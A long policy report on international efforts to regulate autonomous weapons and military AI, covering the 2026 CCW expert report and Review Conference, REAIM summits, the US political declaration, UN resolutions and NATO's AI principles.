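Two years later the parties agreed on wording that both camps could accept. They told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, and opponents as notes. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined all the proposals into one "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The group met for 30 days over three years. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text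 was already good enough to negotiate from.

Even a successful text would only have been a step toward possible negotiations, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty to be finished by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### What the governments agreed

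On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted a report that describes what an autonomous weapon is, restates what the law forbids, calls for human control, and states that people remain accountable.

The description of an autonomous weapon took the longest to settle. In paragraph 25, the governments describe a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A November 2024 version said "identify and/or select", so a weapon that only selected targets from a list could have qualified. The current version requires a weapon to be able to do all three.

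According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out governments' understanding of the paragraph before the group adopted it. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. Officers who pick out a particular formation of trucks have chosen the targets themselves, but if they tell the weapon to look for trucks, the weapon selects the targets and counts as autonomous.

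The Russian drone at the Zaporizhzhia gas station would be hard to classify. If Ukrainian officials are right about its code, it looks like an autonomous weapon. But its operators chose the station, and a Russian lawyer might argue that everything there was one specific group of targets.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari raises a different problem in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, a drone may spot a target, a distant computer may classify it and the closest gun may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under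 the new wording, a sensor could become part of an autonomous weapon just because it might send data to one. The sensor might then need its own legal review, and Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended that.

On prohibitions, the governments mostly restated existing law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with international law. These restrictions add little, because using such weapons was already unlawful. The ICRC complained that the report repeats general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use autonomous weapons.

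In the more important passage, on the role of people, the governments agreed that control and human judgement are needed to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets the limits of a mission and then goes off duty might count as exercising them, as might the president who approves a launch rule months in advance. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

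Governments agreed to human control as a means of obeying the law. That link is also a weakness, because a government that trusts its software could claim it needs very little control to comply.

The governments also agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the report covers bias in the software, testing and legal reviews.

### The last day of the talks

A week later, delegates from Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Panama and Switzerland complained about what the text had lost, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Their statements can be used to compare the result with the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025.

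| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | A ban on their use | No such ban |
| Weapons that change their own mission settings | No significant changes without a human | No such rule |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | No mention |
| Weapons that someone has significantly modified | A new check that they are lawful | No such check |

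Several delegates also regretted losing the words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability". Brazil said these had been in every earlier version, but the December draft has none of them, although it covers some of the same ground in other words. Ireland traced them to the chair's draft of 5 June 2026, so they may have been added and removed between versions.

Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes without naming them. On the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin quoted two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The Washington Post later published a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to Xinhua, the newspaper found that in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off, American and Russian diplomats had removed the requirements for predictable and reliable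 weapons and for attention to ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the newspaper also found the two countries had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, but Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States, so it seems well established that both countries weakened the text. It is much less clear which of them asked for which deletion.

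The American delegation gave a milder explanation at the preparatory meeting, saying that the group had run out of time on some issues, including when to review modified weapons, and should return to them. That could be true of modified weapons, since deciding how big a software update has to be to count as a modification is technically awkward, but it is a less convincing explanation for deleting a general reference to ethics.

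American negotiators may also have wanted to avoid promising other countries something that their own government might soon drop. In June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive contains provisions similar to some that were removed in Geneva, and by late September the Pentagon had not published a new version.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

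The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to start negotiations at once, and proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

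India also wanted to keep deliberating, and it suggested that governments compare how they put the agreed elements into practice. The treaty's supporters thought continuing the same discussions was the worst option. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat itself. The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the old mandate had been completed and called it an "ex-mandate".

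A procedural dispute nearly kept the CCW Review Conference from discussing autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the custom of letting observer organisations speak throughout CCW meetings. Its main target was the European Union, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised" way, and wanted any party to be able to cut the whole segment short. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers say. The United States also disagreed with Russia on this. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda because of the dispute. Russia then blocked the Review Conference's agenda on the opening day, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

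Delegates did reach the mandate later in the week, and then spent two days weakening it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes in the wording. He works for Lex International, writes as a supporter of a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but his account of the sequence is detailed:

1. Schialer's proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week.
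2. By Thursday evening, brackets marked all its main points as disputed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the old mandate.
3. On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that was.
4. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
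5. At about two in the morning, the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected.
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

As a result, the parties have adopted a mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but a treaty is still only proposed. According to the legal news site Jurist, the group will recommend at the end of that period whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

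Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Switzerland has a point about the wording, since writing an instrument goes further than listing its elements. The vague word "instrument" also doesn't rule out a binding treaty. The parties used it in their 2002 mandate on remnants of war, which led to a binding protocol in 2003 that the United States and Russia both later joined. But that mandate said "negotiate", and the two countries weren't determined to prevent a treaty, as they are now. Either can object again in 2028.

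### How many countries want a treaty?

Campaigners and diplomats quote several totals, and they measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | September 2026 | States that had called for negotiations, of which 70 were CCW parties |
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | Votes for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee |
| 98 | November 2026 | States that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one |

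In the UN's First Committee, the disarmament committee where all members can vote, 163 states supported a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no, and nine states abstained. The 163 votes are easy to misread as support for a binding treaty, but the resolution did not ask for the instrument to be binding, so a government could vote yes and still want voluntary guidelines. In 2023, 164 states had supported a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. The number of supporters has therefore not grown, although the later resolution asked for more.

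The figure of 98 is closer to the number of governments that would accept a binding treaty, but being "open to" a negotiation is a weak commitment. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a tally by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. The 98 also shouldn't be treated as a share of the CCW's 128 parties, because the September count of 76 included six countries outside the convention.

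### Where China, India, Israel, Britain and France stand

At the preparatory meeting, China's delegate supported developing rules within the CCW but did not call for a treaty. When he spoke of "consensus-based negotiations", he meant negotiations over the group's next mandate. In 2018 China had backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they were launched, so the ban would have covered very few. Amnesty International has listed China, India, the United States and Russia as countries that prefer national guidelines or existing law.

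India opposed a treaty in 2021 and has since taken a middle position. It called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the conference to endorse them, but it warned against stigmatising new technology.

Israel's position is closest to the American one. It voted no in the First Committee and stressed that the September report does not settle what kind of instrument should follow.

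The position of Britain, another opponent in 2021, has become less clear. It was not among the five countries that voted no in October. Its delegate asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", a requirement that in practice gives the least willing governments a large say.

France has moved the furthest of the five toward a treaty. Its delegate favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, and said the next mandate could be for negotiations. He added that France would work toward any mandate that could win consensus.

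### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. The United States also wants to build on existing law. It favours voluntary norms, more detailed work on how the current rules apply, and exchanges in which governments describe their own practice.

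There is a sensible argument for this position. A treaty has to set its limits in advance, but what counts as a careful attack depends on the circumstances. A one-hour limit on an autonomous weapon's search, for example, could be too loose in a city and needlessly strict over open sea. Governments can also revise guidelines much faster than treaties, which is useful when the technology changes every year.

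The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots would also ban any that inherently operate without meaningful human control. Austria worries that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military trucks along 30 kilometres of road, out of radio contact, for six hours. The law requires her to take all feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether six hours is too long, given that a refugee convoy might turn onto the road in the fifth hour. An American lawyer and an Austrian one could disagree and both have respectable arguments. Either voluntary guidelines or a treaty might bring them closer together, but only a treaty would oblige their governments to accept the same answer. On this kind of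 question, Austria seems right that existing law leaves a gap.

Autonomous weapons that target soldiers raise a different problem, because the law already has rules on attacking soldiers and campaigners want to change them. An armed force may lawfully attack enemy soldiers unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Supporters of a ban argue that software can't reliably recognise a surrender, and that it is degrading to let a machine pick out people to kill. A government that wants such weapons can't answer either objection by saying that existing law is enough. It has to argue that the weapons are acceptable, or even better than the alternatives.

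Russia's claim about reducing harm is the beginning of such an argument, but its delegate gave no evidence for it. The claim could be true, since human pilots also panic, tire and misidentify people, but little public data compares them with autonomous weapons.

The legal case for binding rules therefore looks stronger than the case against them. But a treaty might not change much on the battlefield, because the countries that most need persuading could refuse to join, and checking that members comply may be very hard.

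### Could willing countries make a treaty elsewhere?

Governments have twice agreed to ban weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after talks within it disappointed them. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year, and 122 did. In November 2006 a CCW conference failed to start negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway invited governments to talks outside the convention, and 107 of them adopted a ban in May 2008. Each separate process took around 15 months to produce a treaty.

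Just before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" on autonomous weapons, modelled on the two treaties. The process is still only a proposal.

The landmine treaty shows how much such a process can achieve without the great powers. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but US forces laid almost no anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards.

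War in Europe has since shown how fragile this was. Russia laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they would leave the mine ban treaty, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines for defence. Cluster munitions have a similar history. Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined the ban on them, both used them, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. Lithuania withdrew from the ban in 2025.

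A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to reach than the one on anti-personnel mines. Many generals had decided by the 1990s that they could manage without those mines, whereas armies now see autonomy as the answer to jamming. Ukraine and its neighbours would be unlikely to give it up while Russia kept it. Campaigners against mines could also point to thousands of people who had lost limbs, while the known victims of autonomous weapons are few and the machine's role is often disputed. Compliance would also be harder to verify than when a country destroys its mines in front of witnesses, because a software update could make a drone autonomous again.

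A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would also do almost nothing to reduce the danger of an accident between them. But it could still lead its members to refuse to export autonomous weapons or their parts, and a narrow ban on weapons that target people might create the kind of stigma that kept American landmines in storage.

The General Assembly offers another way around the veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly a few days later and passed it by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 don't show that autonomous weapons could follow the same route, because those governments voted for talks in the CCW, and some of the strongest supporters of talks want to stay there. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to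 another forum. In August the UN and the ICRC said that the CCW conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Governments that share this view now have a reason to wait until the expert group finishes in 2028.

Governments could negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons and still continue talks in the CCW. CCW talks on cluster munitions went on for three years after a separate treaty banned the weapons in 2008. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many of them. The protocol failed because about 50 governments, most of which had accepted the ban, refused to join a consensus.

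## What have summits and voluntary declarations achieved?

Since 2023, governments have made voluntary commitments on military AI at three international summits and in a US-led declaration. The commitments have become more practical over time, but fewer governments signed the latest ones, and the United States and China did not. There is little clear evidence that any of these texts has changed how an armed force behaves.

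All of these efforts cover military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that fall outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. They wanted companies and researchers to attend as well as diplomats, and about 2,000 people came. The organisers chose not to invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

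The result was a Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), in which governments mostly "recognised" the benefits of AI, their own inability to foresee all its risks, and similar points. They also said they would work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invited each other to write national strategies. In one paragraph they sum up the problem well: adopting AI too late may put a country at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm.

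GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 states behind the Call, including the United States and China. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra put the number above 60 (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). Critics quoted in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* pointed out that the Call wasn't binding and didn't address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

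The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that 61 states supported (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). The United States endorsed it and China did not (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) repeats the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States to keep human control over all critical steps toward using nuclear weapons, which may be one reason China did not endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted a narrower promise of human control, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

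The third text, Pathways to Action, came out of the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 57 to just over 60 | 61 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| United States and China | Both | United States only | Neither |
| Testing | A warning about adopting AI without enough of it | A promise to discuss testing protocols | Build testing into procurement |
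| Legal review of weapons | Nothing | Encourage good procedures | Conduct reviews |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control of critical actions | Nothing |
| Crises between rivals | Concern about escalation | Encourage confidence-building measures | Consider ways to communicate in a crisis |

The 2026 text is stronger on testing than earlier texts. Governments agreed to promote testing that clears a system only for the uses in which it has been tested and passed. Under this approach, an army that had tested a drone's software on trucks on open roads would need to test it again before sending the drone into a city. REAIM (2026) also lists training before troops use a system in operations, records that investigators can check afterwards, a way to report incidents, and a national official in charge of responsible AI.

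Much of the wording is weak, though. Governments are to "consider" crisis communication, "encourage" clear chains of command, and arrange visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". A defence ministry could comply with the first of these by briefly considering a hotline and deciding against it.

All three texts count as endorsed. None has a procedure for checking whether the governments that signed did anything afterwards.

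### Why did fewer countries sign?

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit had signed the joint declaration when the summit closed (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The number had risen to 40 by the end of the month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45, still clearly down from 61.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. It also suggests that governments lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026.

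Another reason, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, was that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The list of signatories fits her explanation fairly well. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing, although all five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier. The United States opposed that resolution, so a wish to avoid annoying Washington would explain their absence only if the Greenland dispute had made them more careful. The resolution only set up a meeting, while the summit text dealt with how armed forces buy, test and use AI. Four of the five were also leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

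The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them. This describes a ban on a useful weapon well, but is less convincing for most of what the countries in A Coruña discussed, because an army that tests its software and trains its officers usually fights better.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst, Jin, who says Beijing found principles such as "responsible use" too vague and feared the framework would lock in Western technological dominance. Vagueness can't be the whole reason China declined, since it signed the much vaguer 2023 text. The fear of dominance is more plausible, and it fits China's preference for the UN, where the Netherlands and South Korea don't decide who is invited.

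For a few months it was unclear whether a fourth summit would take place. In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host it (Citizen Digital, *Kenya named first African host of global military AI Summit in 2027*, 2026). The summit is due in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) expects that Kenya will have to address the question of what the summit offers that other forums don't.

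### The American declaration

The United States presented its own text at The Hague in 2023 and released the final version, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, that November. It is shorter than the summit texts and consists mainly of ten measures for armed forces.

Governments that endorse the declaration say they will give each military AI system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and keep its design open to audit. Senior officials should review the uses with the most serious consequences, and systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, according to a summary from the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. The measures also include legal reviews and training against automation bias. The final version omitted an early draft's promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

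The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reports that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and more than 50 by the end of 2024. China and Russia never joined.

This declaration went further than the summits in that the endorsing states set up working groups to carry it out. One dealt with assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended, and the others with accountability and oversight. Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and Austria shared leadership with the United States. The states also held expert meetings, exchanged practices and helped less experienced members, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

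By July 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The endorsements still stand, but the working groups, which operated briefly, appear to have stopped. Other members could restart them without the United States, though none seems to have tried.

Signing the declaration required the United States to change very little, because the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles already covered much of the same ground. The United States could gain by persuading other armed forces to copy its rules, mainly through the working groups.

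### The Global Commission

The Hague summit also led to an independent panel of experts, the Global Commission on REAIM. South Korea launched the panel's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025. RSIS compared the report's five main recommendations with what governments accepted in A Coruña five months later.

Governments took up two of the five proposals. They agreed to base military AI on international law and ethical principles, and to have national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. Most governments could say they already did both. They did not take up a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, or a central network of experts. These three remain proposals because they would have created a legal duty or needed a budget.

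The commission also saw value in databases of the risks and side effects of military AI systems. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that some people at the summit hoped governments might at least agree on a shared database of incidents. That would be useful for testing, because a fault that one army discovers in its drones may well exist in another's. But reporting a fault also reveals a weakness to enemies, so a working database would probably start among allies.

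### The General Assembly and the Geneva meeting

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the same year. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Even so, the secretary-general recommended a dedicated UN process for the rest of military AI.

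The second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China voted yes, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted no. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but said this one risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance of AI, as Klare reported.

The 167 votes committed governments to much less than the 45 signatures from A Coruña did. Governments agreed to hold one three-day meeting and to have UN staff write a factual summary of it for the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to UNODA's (2026) invitation.

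UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States, to discuss military AI. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the options ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on none of these, though most thought they should keep talking. Privacy International reminded them, in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that human rights law already binds states in war as well as peace.

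Most governments wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, but Just Security points out that American objections had already prevented formal meetings there that year.

Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might bring Russia and the United States into a new working group. But the same rule helped the two countries weaken the text on autonomous weapons. A group that decides by vote would probably lose them but could still finish a document. That document would be nearly useless for setting rules about crises between great powers. It could still help with testing, training and legal reviews, because a country gains from doing these well whether or not its rivals do.

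Both resolutions count as endorsed, and the working group was still only a proposal in July 2026.

### Has any of this changed what armed forces do?

The best evidence that the summits have had an effect comes from five regional meetings that their hosts held in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a report on those meetings, found that states in every region described "tangible progress" since 2024. They had written, reviewed or begun to carry out national AI strategies and defence policies, and they shared good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina attributes this progress partly to sustained regional dialogue.

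She attended all five meetings and heard the governments' accounts first-hand. But they were describing their own achievements to the hosts of the process, and two of those hosts, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study. More importantly, an army that starts to buy AI needs a policy for it whether or not its government attended a summit. Better evidence of the summits' influence would be a training course, contract clause or test procedure that exists because of one of these texts, but clear examples are hard to find.

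The United States had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 summit texts and written a declaration calling for trained users and senior oversight, but it still struck the school in Minab during the war against Iran. According to the military's preliminary findings, the cause was outdated targeting data. AI's role in the strike is unclear, and one strike can't show whether the commitments had any effect on the other 13,000 targets. But endorsing such commitments evidently doesn't guarantee that someone has checked the data before an attack.

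The summits have had some smaller results. At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, though it was still looking for companies to help develop them. At each regional meeting in 2025, officials worked through a fictional case, deciding what evidence to demand before buying an AI system and what to do when something went wrong. For a small defence ministry where nobody has bought such a system before, the exercise may have been more useful than the summit texts.

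### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of voluntary norms argue that these norms can shape behaviour while a treaty is out of reach. RSIS (2025) makes this case for the Blueprint, and a precedent supports it. In 2008, 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies. Many of those companies then signed a code of conduct, and experts turned its principles into a standard that auditors could check. The Pentagon began to require the standard in its contracts, so a company that ignored it could lose business.

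Voluntary norms for cyberspace set a discouraging precedent. In 2015 a UN expert group with a Russian member agreed on several such norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the group's report. That same day, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

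The main difference is that customers could enforce the Montreux principles by refusing to pay. Defence ministries have the same power over companies that sell them AI, so the promises about testing and records have a reasonable chance of becoming practice. Nobody has that kind of power over how a government behaves in a crisis. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) gives a related warning that the Blueprint will achieve little unless governments commit resources to it.

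More seriously, critics worry that governments sign declarations to avoid a treaty. This could well have been true of the United States in 2023 and 2024, when it promoted voluntary measures and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. But it doesn't explain who signed at A Coruña. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama all did, and Bruun and colleagues list them among the 42 countries that said in September 2025 they were ready to move toward negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States, which did most to prevent such negotiations, did not sign. By 2026 the countries accepting voluntary rules were largely the ones that wanted more rules, so the summits were probably not what kept them from getting a treaty. The summits may still have taken up time they needed for other work, since small foreign ministries have only a few people to send to all these meetings.

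RSIS suggests that the next summit move from outcome documents to putting limits into practice. Kenya could start by asking each of the 45 governments to bring one page to Nairobi naming the official responsible for military AI and stating whether the country reviews new AI weapons for lawfulness and whether its contracts require tests for each intended use. Governments could answer without revealing how any weapon works, and they could see which others had not answered.

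## What have NATO and other allied groups adopted?

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, and in June 2026 its military headquarters cleared the Maven Smart System for full use. A certification standard was supposed to turn the principles into checks on software such as Maven. NATO planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but almost three years later there is no public sign of it. Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further in exchanging AI models with each other, but mostly in trials.

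### One ally's software, another ally's rockets

NATO's 32 members struggle to connect things much simpler than AI, including the radios, sensors, data formats and command platforms mentioned in Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*. A message can arrive intact and still be useless if the two armies' computers label a truck differently. A NATO standard, STANAG 5636, is meant to give data the same meaning in every system. But information may also have to pass through a gateway that controls what one country releases to another, according to *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), a report from the Lithuanian university MRU.

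With AI, the receiving army also has to decide how far to trust what it gets. Suppose country A flies a reconnaissance drone, and its software marks a vehicle behind enemy lines as a missile launcher. Country B has the only rockets in range. Before firing, B's officer needs to know:

- whether the software recognised a launcher or only a large vehicle
- how old the report is, since a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds
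- whether anyone in A's army has looked at the picture
- which version of the software A used, and in what terrain and weather A had tested it
- what else is near the vehicle, which A's camera may show and B's screen may not

A has questions too:

- what weapon B will use and how wide an area it will hit
- whether a person in B's army will make the decision
- whether A may lawfully help, for example if A has joined the ban on cluster munitions and B has not
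- what the rockets actually hit, so that A can correct its software

A could honestly report a good test result and still badly mislead B's officer, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common launchers are. If A's software flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other large vehicles, and half the vehicles in A's test were launchers, 98% of the flags in the test were correct. But on the road that B is about to strike, perhaps only one large vehicle in 20 is a launcher. For every 1,000 large vehicles there, the software would flag about 48 launchers and 19 other vehicles, so only about 71% of its flags would be correct.

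Allies have an older method for dealing with differences in their legal limits. In coalition air campaigns, a government can post an officer known as a "red card holder" to the joint headquarters, who can refuse to let the country's aircraft or bases take part in a strike. This works if the officer has time to read about each target. That would hardly have been possible at the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran in 2026.

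### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In the public summary, NATO commits itself and its members to six principles for the AI they develop and consider deploying:

| Principle | What the allies promised | What it could mean for the rocket strike |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law | A and B each check their own obligations |
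| Responsibility and accountability | Keep clear human responsibility | They settle in advance who answers for a wrong target |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems suitably understandable and open to review | B can find out why the software flagged the vehicle |
| Reliability | Define each use and test for it throughout the system's life | A tells B where its tests apply |
| Governability | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off | Either side can stop the feed |
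| Bias mitigation | Take steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data | A looks for gaps in its training pictures |

The reliability principle is the most useful of the six for B because it ties testing to a defined use. If A has defined the use as "finding launchers in open desert", B's officer at least knows not to rely on the system in a town.

The principles are much vaguer about the role of people, calling for "appropriate human-machine interaction" without requiring anyone to approve each target. The summary never mentions autonomous weapons. NATO describes its six principles as a baseline, and some allies already had their own national principles. Two members can therefore both comply and still disagree about whether B may fire without looking at A's picture.

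Persuading armies to behave alike was only part of the purpose. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study of the alliance's approach to innovation, points out that NATO had struggled to gain credibility with private companies and wanted to show them that it was ethical and trustworthy. General wording is good enough for that, but less helpful to an engineer who has to decide whether a 2% false alarm rate is acceptable.

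NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, mainly to take account of generative AI, which writes text and computer code. They kept the six principles. The goals added in the new summary include increasing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance and putting in place the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI. The testing would draw on a network of test centres attached to DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups. The network had 182 centres in 28 countries by March 2024.

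A shared network of laboratories would make it easier for one ally to repeat another's tests. But nothing in the summary of NATO's updated AI strategy commits allies to share their test results or accept each other's. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO had then released only this summary, which had few details.

The principles are NATO's official policy, so its own headquarters and agencies count as having adopted them. "Endorsed" is closer to the truth for the members' armed forces, because each government decides how to put the principles into its own orders.

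### What happened to the certification standard?

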